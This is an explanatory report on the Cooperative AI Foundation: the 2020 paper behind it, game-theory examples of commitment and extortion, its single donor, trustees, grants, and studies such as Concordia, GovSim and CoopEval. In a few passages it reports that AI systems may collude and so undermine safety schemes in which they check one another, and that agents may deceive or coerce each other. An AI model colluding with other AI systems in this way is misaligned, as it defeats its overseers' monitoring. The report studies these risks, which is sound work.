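# The Cooperative AI Foundation: its origins, money, grants and report on multi-agent risks

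## What is the Cooperative AI Foundation, and what idea was it set up to pursue?

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a UK charity that funds research on how AI systems cooperate with one another and with people. It started in 2021 with a $15 million pledge from one donor. It makes research grants, supports PhD students, and runs seminars and an online course. In 2025 it published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. Its stated mission is to support research that raises the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for everyone's benefit.

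Cooperative intelligence means, roughly, the skills and methods that let AI systems achieve or promote cooperation. Much AI safety research studies whether a single system does what its owner wants. CAIF's leaders worry instead that systems which are perfectly safe on their own may still contribute to harm through their interactions, as they wrote in their 2024 strategy.

### The 2020 paper

The idea comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), whose eight authors worked at Oxford, the AI company DeepMind and the University of Waterloo. The paper defines cooperative AI as research that uses AI, or builds AI systems, to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. This broad definition includes translation software that lets two people do business, a car that can negotiate a junction, and a better voting rule.

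One reason to make cooperative AI its own field was that AI researchers had concentrated on contests. Chess, go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Such games are rare. In a standard catalogue of 144 simple two-player games, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet when Dafoe and colleagues counted the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, they found that around 10–15% were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. They sorted the papers by keyword, which they admit is a rough proxy, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

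The other part concerns alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what people intend. An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal with some independence, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Alignment researchers work on the "vertical" relation between agent and principal. Dafoe and colleagues focused on the "horizontal" relation between several principals who want different things, and they took those wants as given. Alignment doesn't settle this problem, because two agents that serve their principals faithfully can still deadlock, just as two loyal lawyers can.

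The authors didn't claim to have discovered the problem, which economists, biologists and political scientists had worked on for decades. The computer scientist Sarit Kraus had also argued in 1997 for studying mixed-motive settings, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. The authors called the new field a bet that a common goal and vocabulary would help researchers in these areas have productive conversations. They also wanted to start early, before society locked in poor conventions for how machines deal with each other.

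Most of the paper is about four capabilities, which its authors introduce with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding.** A car does better if it can tell whether the pedestrian staring at a phone has noticed it, or that another driver urgently needs to cross several lanes.
- **Communication.** It has to read a police officer's wave, and warn the cars behind it about debris, including cars from other manufacturers.
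- **Commitment.** Car A wants to cut across busy traffic. Car B will make room, but only if A commits to moving on and not staying in B's lane.
- **Institutions.** Drivers as a group could gain from well-designed congestion charges, or from a navigation app that spreads traffic out while still giving each driver a reason to follow it.

Each item addresses a problem that the earlier ones don't solve. Understanding the other driver isn't enough if you both need to pick the same plan and can't talk. If you can talk but each have a reason to lie, somebody has to be able to make a binding commitment, and that often takes a court, a reputation system or some other shared structure.

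### What commitment can do

Commitment is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. Suppose agents A and B each choose to cooperate or to defect. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Better information won't help, because both agents already know all the payoffs.

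An enforceable penalty of 3 for defecting makes cooperation A's best choice whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − 3 = −2 by defecting. The same is true for B, so both agents cooperate and get 3 without incurring the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would work, since 2 is the most an agent can gain by defecting.

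Dafoe and colleagues describe a solution that needs no penalty, in which A binds itself to cooperate if and only if B does. B then gets 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. The condition is essential because if A bound itself to cooperate unconditionally, B would defect and get 5.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real AI systems behave like this by having six language models play four games of this kind. With no way to bind themselves, the models defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned step by step. The researchers then tried four remedies: repeated play against the same partner, repeated play against changing partners with visible track records, a mediator that could make decisions for players who chose to use it, and contracts that moved payoffs between players based on their actions. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated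 play worked much less well when partners changed. Cooperation under these mechanisms increased when the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models spread.

That is good evidence for the 2020 argument, with two caveats. The software guaranteed that every contract held, whereas in real life somebody has to build and pay for the enforcement. Co-author Vincent Conitzer also advises CAIF. Still, the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, as the theory requires, and the rules changed their behaviour without anyone having to make them nicer.

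### The same power, used for extortion

A could also use its ability to bind itself to threaten B. It commits to destroying 4 of B's value unless B gives it 2. A would lose 1 by carrying out the threat.

Without the commitment, B can ignore the threat, because once B has refused, A would lose 1 and gain nothing by carrying it out. With the commitment, A has to carry it out if B refuses, and B knows this. B loses 2 by paying and 4 by refusing, so B pays. A gains the 2 that B loses, so there is no joint gain. If B refuses anyway, A loses 1 and B loses 4, for a joint loss of 5.

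Dafoe and colleagues raised the objection that their own programme could promote dual-use abilities, which help cooperation but can also serve coercion. Understanding people helps you find their weak points, and threats need much the same credibility as promises. Cooperation and coercion can be hard to separate even in good cases. A legal contract works partly because breaking it brings punishment, and the penalty of 3 in the first example is also a threat.

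Cooperation can also do harm without anyone making threats, because it only has to benefit those taking part. Criminals, for example, also use reputation systems to cooperate. If A and B in the payoff table are rival shops, and "cooperate" means "keep prices high", the penalty of 3 holds a price-fixing cartel together at the expense of customers, who don't appear in the table.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" hypothesises that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off on balance. It gives three reasons for this. The first is that benefits to cooperators are the main effect of such gains, while harms to outsiders are side effects. The second is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when both chess players train. The third is that history has favoured larger cooperative groups over parasitic ones.

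The cancelling argument looks weakest for commitment. If B can bind itself never to pay before A makes the threat, A has no reason to make it. Each side therefore wants to commit first, and if both commit at once, they end up with the joint loss of 5. *7 Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, covers this problem, which it calls a "commitment race". Dafoe and colleagues grant that cancelling works best where coercion only transfers wealth.

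The argument from history also has a weakness. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, the host brought up factory farming, in which better cooperation among humans harmed farm animals. Dafoe called it a nice example of exclusion, and said that people could be left behind in the same way if AI systems cooperate much better with each other than with humans. Dafoe also named collusion as probably one of the programme's biggest downsides for safety, because many safety schemes rely on AI systems checking one another. Dafoe still thinks the hypothesis is "probably true".

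### Can anyone separate the two?

CAIF responds to these concerns with the idea of differential progress. It says it wants to support research that advances abilities which raise welfare across a wide range of situations more than it advances dual-use abilities. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for this approach in a CAIF seminar in March 2022. They said researchers would have to define and measure differential progress rigorously to know whether the field was achieving it, and they presented early-stage work on both.

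CAIF's charitable objects, which Open Charities reproduces, define cooperative intelligence as methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation. That definition would include the methods of a cartel. In a personal post for beginners, *Cooperative AI*, a CAIF staff member preferred a definition in which agents pursue their goals in ways that also promote social welfare. This excludes the cartel, but applying it requires measuring the welfare of everyone affected, including customers who had no part in the cartel's agreement. The same staff member reported that people in the field had not agreed on a definition of cooperative AI.

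In its course, CAIF describes essentially every ability that gives an agent influence over others as dual-use, and concedes that what differential progress would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". CAIF says that in practice, researchers weigh the risks whenever they choose a project or decide whether to publish. This is sensible, but it doesn't set a standard for rejecting a grant proposal.

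The prospects look better for devices than for skills. Dafoe and colleagues asked whether commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, might favour cooperation over coercion. In the example, they do. B would agree to the penalty, which raises its payoff from 1 to 3, but not to the extortion, which lowers its payoff by 2. So a designer can block that form of extortion by offering agents only commitments that both must sign. This wouldn't block the cartel, because both shops would sign. According to the course, no clear technical line divides cooperation from collusion. Requiring signatures also does nothing to limit how an agent uses skills such as spotting weaknesses or sounding honest.

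*Cooperative AI* offers another defence, which is that developers elsewhere are building these abilities anyway, so the field's job is to study and steer them. This seems right, since the general-purpose models in *CoopEval* could already reason about strategy. But it supports CAIF's role as a watchdog more than as a builder of cooperative machines, and the foundation has moved some way towards being a watchdog. Its 2024 strategy says it seeks to "control" cooperation rather than "encourage" it, because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. Its 2026 seminars included one on auditing collusion and another on agents' capacity to persuade, deceive and coerce each other.

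### From workshop to charity

The paper and the foundation came out of the same small group. Dafoe and co-authors had a first draft in August 2019. In June 2020 a statement of aims went to possible co-organisers of a workshop. Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020) held the workshop, *Cooperative AI*, on 12 December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Dafoe and Thore Graepel of DeepMind gave the opening remarks, according to the NeurIPS programme. The paper's current draft is dated 15 December.

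On 4 May 2021 six researchers, who had each helped write the paper, organise the workshop or both, made the case to a wider audience in a *Nature* commentary, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021), the commentary's main claim is that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. *CoopEval* gives that claim mixed support, since general-purpose models learned to use contracts and mediators sensibly but defected without them.

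The commentary also announced the foundation. CAIF's website at the time described it as "forthcoming", and four of its five prospective trustees were among the workshop's nine organisers. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that Dafoe has led, credits the 2020 paper with bringing about the foundation. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered CAIF on 12 December 2022, exactly two years after the workshop.

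CAIF judges possible work by three tests that are common among philanthropic funders:

- **Importance:** is the research likely to contribute to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, for the benefit of all? A result that impresses other specialists isn't enough.
- **Neglectedness:** would the work happen anyway? If several groups are already racing to solve a problem, CAIF sees less reason to pay for it.
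- **Tractability:** does the area lend itself to progress?

The foundation looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer. It counts the people and organisations around AI systems as part of "advanced AI".

On neglectedness, CAIF claims in its 2024 strategy that only a tiny fraction of AI research capacity goes into interactions between AI systems, but it gives no figure. Tewolde and colleagues found only two benchmarks on multi-agent systems among the hundreds on three public leaderboards in April 2026. This partly supports the claim, though leaderboards don't show what companies study in private. Neglectedness and tractability don't address whether research could cause harm, and importance does so only through the words "for the benefit of all". CAIF therefore has to rely on differential progress to screen out dangerous work, but it has yet to publish an agreed measure of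 it.

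## Who pays for the foundation, and who runs it?

There is no agreed measure of differential progress, so a lot depends on the judgement of those who run and fund CAIF. Almost all the money comes from one donor, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. CAIF's board has always included people from large AI companies and someone linked to that donor.

### One donor, three names

The donor started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement. It later changed its name to Macroscopic Ventures. CAIF used "Polaris" in its 2023 accounts and "Macroscopic" in its 2024 accounts, which it signed in July 2025.

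The donor pledged the $15 million in early May 2021. According to the EA Forum entry, its assets were about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in holdings that were hard to sell. By July 2022 the figure had fallen to about $200 million. The pledge could therefore have been anywhere from 4% to a third of the donor's assets at the time.

Some of its early money came from cryptocurrency. Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded the donor charity and was a founding trustee of CAIF, had been chief of staff at FTX, the crypto exchange that went bankrupt in 2022. According to ABI's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, a summary of reporting by WSJ Pro Bankruptcy, FTX let early employees buy its digital token for 5 cents, weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly took $562,000 of his salary as about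 11.2 million tokens and had FTX send them to the charity, which made millions by selling them in 2019 and 2020.

Donnelly's lawyer disputes that this was improper. In Mintz's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, the lawyer describes the tokens as unpaid wages that never belonged to the exchange and says nobody has accused Donnelly of misconduct. No source traces CAIF's pledge to those tokens in particular.

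### Is the commitment $15 million or $11.4 million?

CAIF's website still gives the $15 million figure, but its annual reports use other numbers. CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* records an instalment from a four-year commitment of £8.95 million. The 2024 report describes a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. These are almost certainly the same commitment, because the two amounts match at about $1.27 to the pound.

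No source reconciles either figure with the $15 million. The most likely explanation is that the four-year commitment of $11.4 million was what remained of the original $15 million pledge at the start of 2023. The $3.6 million difference matches the £2.84 million in grant income that CAIF recorded before 2023, converted at $1.27 to the pound. The match could be partly luck, since exchange rates moved a lot in 2022 and CAIF may have had other donors then. But it's a better guess than adding the two commitments to get $26.4 million.

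If the four years began in 2023, they end in 2026. The first two instalments came to about £4.3 million, which would leave roughly £4.6 million for 2025 and 2026.

The size of the commitment is CAIF's own figure, from a trustees' report that the auditor's opinion doesn't cover. The audited figures do support the yearly payments. For 2024, CAIF reports a $3.0 million instalment and audited grant income of £2.36 million, which is the same amount at $1.27 to the pound.

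The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) also calls the money an "endowment" on its website. An endowment is usually a lump sum that a charity invests to fund its work from the returns. CAIF instead receives instalments and spends them, so it will need new money when they run out.

### Income, spending and reserves

| Period | Income | Spending | Reserves at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to 30 June 2022 | £418,725 | £292,021 | £126,704 |
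| July to December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £2,084,607 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,731,887 | £2,720,897 |

The Charity Commission's *Financial history* lists £2.4 million of income and almost no spending for CAIF in the period ending 31 December 2022. That period lasted only six months, which is easy to miss because the figures appear next to those for two full years. Most of the money also hadn't arrived by then. The Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts to December 2022 show £201,436 in the bank and £2.26 million in prepayments and income still to come.

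CAIF normally counts a grant as spent in the year it offers it, even if it pays the money later. This helps explain how it ran a deficit of £374,531 in 2023 while its bank balance rose by £3.4 million. In 2024 spending fell by about a quarter because CAIF committed less in grants, although staff costs more than doubled to £381,545.

From its start to the end of 2024, CAIF took in £7.18 million and spent £4.46 million. Its reserves would have covered about 19 months of spending at the 2024 rate. The trustees call this "way in excess" of their reserves policy, which requires only three months of operating costs, or about £150,000. CAIF kept its reserves in cash that earned no interest. At 4%, the £3.96 million it had in the bank at the end of 2024 would have earned about £158,000 a year.

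CAIF has filed accounts for 2025, according to a copy of the company register, but the Charity Commission's financial history stops at 2024.

### Living on one funder

The donor's instalments made up 99% of CAIF's income in 2023 and more than 99% in 2024. The rest was mostly event funding.

A four-year commitment lets a small charity offer grants that run for several years. The money is also unrestricted, so the trustees can spend it on anything that serves CAIF's charitable purposes. This suggests that the donor does not want close control, because a donor that did would normally earmark its gifts.

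Macroscopic still has a lot of influence even though it doesn't earmark its money, because CAIF would have to shrink or find another donor if the payments stopped. The dependence is mostly one-way. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, so an instalment the size of CAIF's in 2024 would be about a tenth of that. Macroscopic says in its profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, also titled *Macroscopic Ventures*, that it deploys up to $100 million a year in grants and investments and expects to deploy much more. It probably won't run out of money soon, but it could change its priorities. It also funds work on AI welfare, animal welfare and the risks from malevolent actors, which compete with cooperative AI for the same budget.

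CAIF's leaders seem to have recognised the problem. The trustees' plans for 2024 and 2025 mostly mention other funders as potential supporters of the field, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer* (2026) includes "building a diversified funding base" for CAIF itself among the duties. If the four-year commitment does end in 2026, the new chief executive won't have long to do this.

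### The trustees

CAIF became a company limited by guarantee on 30 June 2021 and a registered charity on 12 December 2022. Many British charities use this form of company because it has no shareholders. Staff work remotely from several countries, and the registered office in Exeter is the address of the auditor, Griffin.

The trustees are legally the company's directors. They set its direction, appoint the top executives and decide their pay, and approve any spending above £200,000. The five founding trustees all served until 2025, when most of the board changed.

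| Trustee | Time on the board | Main position |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founding trustee, chair until 14 May 2025 | Google DeepMind |
| Gillian Hadfield | Founding trustee, chair from 15 May 2025 | Johns Hopkins University |
| Eric Horvitz | Founding trustee, has probably left | Microsoft |
| Dario Amodei | Founding trustee, left 1 March 2025 | Anthropic |
| Ruairi Donnelly | Founding trustee, left 6 June 2025 | Co-founder of the donor |
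| Audrey Tang | Joined 15 May 2025 | Taiwan's cyber ambassador |
| Jesse Clifton | Joined 6 June 2025 | Macroscopic Ventures |
| Thore Graepel | Joined 2 October 2025 | Google DeepMind |

Sources disagree about whether Horvitz is still a trustee. He was one when CAIF signed its accounts on 29 July 2025, and CAIF's website lists him alongside Graepel, who joined that October. But Open Charities' copy of the charity register from May 2026 lists only five trustees: Hadfield, Dafoe, Graepel, Tang and Clifton. The register is more likely to be right, since the website page still has Latin placeholder text and seems unmaintained. Horvitz therefore probably left between July 2025 and May 2026, though no source gives a date.

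Graepel was already involved in the field, and had given the opening remarks with Dafoe at the 2020 workshop. Norman and Hammond (2025) write in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* that he had recently returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team on "post-AGI futures", meaning what happens after AI matches human abilities in all areas.

### The executives

Lewis Hammond has been in CAIF's leadership since at least 2022, first as acting executive director. The chief operating officer left in mid-2023, and CAIF used the vacancy to reorganise. David Norman arrived as managing director that November, and Hammond became research director. The two led the foundation jointly, agreeing priorities and the budget with the trustees. CAIF had an average of six employees in 2024.

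In 2026 CAIF decided to have a single leader. It offered a salary of between £90,000 and £140,000, and told candidates that even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might have to change. On 8 September, Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker would start as CEO in October.

Goebelbecker came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. She worked on strategy there for two years while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. Before that she helped launch a cybersecurity programme worth more than $100 million for New York City, and co-founded a nonprofit that brings people into social-impact jobs. This is useful experience for expanding an organisation and perhaps for raising money. The announcement doesn't mention any research by her on cooperative AI, so CAIF will presumably still rely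 on Hammond, who remains research director, for much of its scientific direction.

### Ties to AI companies and to the donor

Three of the five founding trustees have worked at companies that build advanced AI: Dafoe at Google DeepMind, Horvitz at Microsoft and Amodei as chief executive of Anthropic. Two of the five trustees on the May 2026 register work at Google DeepMind and one works for Macroscopic. These three form a majority, but there's no evidence that they vote as a bloc.

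CAIF's website lists seven advisers:

- **Google DeepMind:** Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes, along with Natasha Jaques, who is also at the University of Washington.
- **OpenAI:** Noam Brown.
- **Universities only:** Jakob Foerster at Oxford, Kate Larson at Waterloo, and Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford.

The donor has had its own links with this group. It invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021, the same month as the pledge to CAIF. Anthropic also named it among the investors in the next round, led by FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried. So for almost four years, one of CAIF's trustees ran a company in which its main donor had invested. The EA Forum entry lists these as "past investments", so it is unclear whether the donor still owns the shares. If it does, the money available for cooperative AI research depends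 partly on how well Anthropic does.

The donor also committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon in September 2021 to help set up Conitzer's cooperative AI laboratory. The donor has always had a link to CAIF's board, because Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, joined the board on the day Donnelly left.

Some of this is hard to avoid in a small field whose founding paper came partly from DeepMind. People inside the companies know what kinds of agents are coming and can act on the research. The concern is that CAIF might be too lenient about products that its trustees' employers sell. One piece of evidence against this is that in 2024, with Dafoe, Horvitz and Amodei all on the board, CAIF pressed for the European Union's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI to include multi-agent risks. CAIF says the drafters accepted most of its additions to the list of risks.

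CAIF also has formal safeguards. Trustees received no pay or expenses in 2023 or 2024. The Charity Commission's *Governance* page lists a CAIF policy on trustees' conflicts of interest but gives only its title. CAIF reported no related-party transactions in either year, and Griffin checked for undisclosed ones as part of its 2024 audit.

That last safeguard is narrow, because accounting rules define a related party mainly by control or significant influence. A donor's grants don't count as related-party transactions just because a trustee co-founded the donor. The rule is meant to expose deals between a charity and its insiders. It would not show whether a trustee's employer affects which research questions CAIF considers important. To assess that, an outsider would have to look at what the foundation has funded.

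## What has the foundation funded, and what has come of it?

CAIF's public lists show 17 research grants from 2021 to July 2025, worth about £2.9 million at rough exchange rates. Nearly a third of that money went to projects led by people who now advise the foundation. The research has produced some useful tests of how AI agents cooperate, and one fairly practical finding, that language models make much better use of contracts than of reputations. There is less evidence on whether it has changed how people build AI systems.

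### How CAIF chooses a grant

CAIF's staff read each application, outside researchers review those that pass, and a Grantmaking Committee that includes external advisers recommends which to fund. The trustees make the final decision on larger grants and the executives decide on the rest. The threshold was £200,000 in CAIF's 2023 accounts and £50,000 in its 2024 accounts. Only five of the 17 grants were above £200,000 but about 14 were above £50,000, so the lower threshold gives the trustees many more grants to decide on.

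The current grant programme had a disappointing first year in 2024. CAIF received just over 350 applications across four deadlines and funded three applications. These grants came to £657,000, down from the £1.81 million it awarded in 2023.

CAIF planned to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024. The three awards came to 42% of that, but the plan also seems to have covered fellowships and small grants. Including those, CAIF spent about two-thirds of the planned amount.

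CAIF's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, published in December 2024, acknowledges several problems with the program. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and CAIF asked for revisions or set conditions on every proposal it funded. It blamed its own communication, because it had deliberately described the scope as broadly as possible. The process also took a lot of senior staff time, and the outside committee members changed from round to round and had other priorities.

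So CAIF was short of proposals it liked, not money. An outsider can't tell whether the proposals were really that weak or CAIF set the bar too high, but CAIF chose to keep the bar and change the process:

- **Two stages.** Applicants first send a short pre-proposal. CAIF invites only the best to write a full one, and they get reviewers' comments while they can still revise it.
- **A narrower scope.** Applicants must choose from a list of research areas.
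- **An early-career track.** Postdoctoral researchers and others at a similar stage can apply for up to £100,000 for a project of up to 12 months. CAIF considers the applicant's promise as well as the project.
- **More power for staff.** Staff now make the final recommendations. Advisers review them and can add their own.

The last change has a drawback, since CAIF originally used outside advisers partly to avoid concentrating decisions in a few hands. But it also gives advisers less control over money for their own field.

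By July 2025 CAIF had listed three grants starting that year and said it had made four more. The three listed grants totalled only about £150,000, so it is unclear whether the new process had increased funding as well as the number of grants.

The £657,000 is also much less than the £1,028,238 that CAIF spent on grants in total in 2024. Of that total, £278,142 went to PhD fellowships and about £71,000 to training programmes and minor costs. The remaining £678,818 went to the universities of Michigan, Washington and Harvard. These payments are almost certainly the three awards, converted from dollars at a different exchange rate.

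### Where the money went

The table shows ten of the 17 grants, taken from *Grants Awarded by the Cooperative AI Foundation* (2024) and *Recent Grants Awarded by the Cooperative AI Foundation* (2025).

| Aim | Recipient | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding laboratories | Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon (FOCAL) | $500,000 | 2021–25 |
| | Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford (FLAIR) | £166,370 | 2021–23 |
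| Measuring cooperation | Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–25 |
| | Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–26 |
| | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT (Melting Pot contest) | $134,175 | 2023–24 |
| Negotiation and norms in language models | Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–25 |
| | Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | 2024–26 |
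| | Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | $213,707 | 2024–27 |
| Coercion and spite | Mia Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–26 |
| | Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | 639,830 kronor (about £50,000) | 2025–26 |

FOCAL works on the game theory and decision theory of cooperation between machines, while FLAIR studies agents that learn alongside other learners. The two largest measurement grants went to teams at Stanford and Michigan. The Stanford team asks people whether one agent helped or hindered another, and models how they reach that judgement. The Michigan team measures how well an agent improves others' welfare, which takes competence as well as good intentions.

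Doshi-Velez's project is the most applied. It uses AI to support negotiators in humanitarian crises, and the plan is to test the method with people who do that job. Most of the other seven grants fund theory. One gives $233,264 to Ariel Procaccia at Harvard to work on ways to combine many people's preferences into one policy for an AI system.

The two grants on coercion and spite address the dual-use problem most directly. Hatz is developing ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce. Taylor is testing whether a model that sees more examples of spiteful behaviour in its training data is more likely to pick up spite as a goal during later training. The two grants make up about 4% of the money on the two lists. That is low for a foundation that worries so much about dual-use abilities, even though some other projects touch on the same problem, including Jaques and Levine's, which covers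 deception.

### Grants to advisers

Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques are all among CAIF's seven advisers. Their grants come to about £910,000, including Levine's share of the one with Jaques.

The grants almost certainly came before the formal adviser roles. Two began in 2021 and one in 2023, and CAIF said in its 2023 accounts that members of its "informal circle of advisors" would take on official roles in 2024. It didn't name those members, so any of the three recipients could already have been advising it informally when it made their grants. None of the listed grants that started in 2024 or later went to an adviser.

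This looks like a funder in a small field asking its strongest grantees for advice, rather than advisers awarding themselves money. But ties like these are common at CAIF. For example, the trustee Jesse Clifton has been affiliated with the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that received the grant on spite.

### The Concordia Contest

CAIF organised the Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 and sponsored it with Google DeepMind. CAIF staff also helped write the paper on the results, which appeared in the NeurIPS 2025 datasets and benchmarks track. An earlier contest, Melting Pot, drew 672 submissions from 117 teams in 2023. Its agents learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, while Concordia's used language models.

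*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) explains that every team used the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2, which stopped richer teams from buying an advantage. Each team wrote its own code around the model to control things like what the agent remembered and how it reasoned before acting.

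The agents then played characters in text-based worlds, where a "Game Master" program decided what happened after each action. The five settings were friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the strike, for example, all the workers gained if enough walked out, but each lost wages by joining.

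In some scenarios the team's agent controlled most of the characters, which tested whether they could keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In others the agent was a newcomer among characters with their own habits and had to adapt to them. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers judged them on 14 they hadn't seen.

The contest attracted 197 participants and 878 submissions. CAIF's accounts report that 15 agents "performed better than the highest baseline agent". Going by their ranking, that was 15 of the 25 final agents, not of all 878 submissions. When Smith and colleagues tested the differences statistically, only five agents were significantly better than the baseline.

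The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Agents did worse when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which cut the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The rankings also depended heavily on which agents were playing. In a final between the top five agents and the baseline, the agent that had ranked first came last.

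Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during practice, so the teams may have tuned them too closely to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 was also a small model, even for 2024, and sometimes produced irrelevant text. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents that companies sell now. The contest did better at CAIF's main stated goal of building a community of researchers working on cooperation among language models.

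### GovSim: sharing a resource

GovSim is a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource and try not to use it up. Suppose a lake holds up to 100 fish, and the number left after each month's catch doubles. Each copy can take 10 fish every month, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 12, 40 fish are left after the first month's catch, and they grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the fish run out.

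*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), the paper that introduced GovSim, reports that only the most powerful models ever kept the resource going, and that even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was key to success. The paper also suggests that agents fail partly because they don't think through what would happen if everyone acted as they do. One remedy was to tell them, before each harvest, how much everyone could take without shrinking the stock.

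CAIF's funding probably didn't lead to this result. Kleiman-Weiner, one of the paper's authors, has a CAIF grant to help develop environments, with GovSim given as an example. But the paper came out in April 2024 and the grant only began that year, so GovSim was more likely a reason for the grant.

### CoopEval: contracts work better than reputations

CAIF has a stronger claim to credit for *CoopEval*, a 2026 study that tested ways of getting language models to cooperate. The foundation supported several of its authors, and joint lead author Emanuel Tewolde is a CAIF PhD fellow. Other funders included Macroscopic Ventures and the German government.

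Tewolde and colleagues collected more than 50,000 decisions. They scaled the results so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened when they simulated a population in which higher-scoring models spread.

| Mechanism | Average score | After higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' wider histories | 0.23 | not measured |
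| Reputation, with partners' own histories only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These gaps are surprising because the researchers proved that every mechanism in the table can sustain full cooperation between rational players, though the proof for the simpler reputation system uses a weaker notion of stability.

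Reputation did worst, and it did even worse when the models were given a wider history. They seem to have struggled to use the extra information, even though it can show whether a partner defected for no reason or to punish a cheat. Under reputation, they even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. If this holds up, the star ratings that work for humans may not suit marketplaces for AI agents.

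Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026), warns against reading too much into the ranking, because the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. For instance, the agents could propose and vote on contracts, but they had no way to agree on what counts as bad behaviour in a reputation system. The near-perfect scores in the last column also depend on weaker models disappearing, which may not happen in a real market.

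Tewolde also describes a follow-up in which models were given a score for how similar they were to their partner. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was random. A dishonest partner might therefore be able to win their cooperation with a made-up score.

### Fellowships and training

CAIF launched its PhD fellowship in autumn 2024. According to its accounts, 150 people applied and 16 got places, eight with full funding. CAIF's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications and 14 places for the second cohort, and a 35% rise in applications. That rise implies about 178 applications in the first year, not 150, and CAIF doesn't explain the difference. The best-ranked fellows in the 2026 cohort get up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. Three of the 14 have supervisors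 who have received CAIF grants, another sign of how small the field is.

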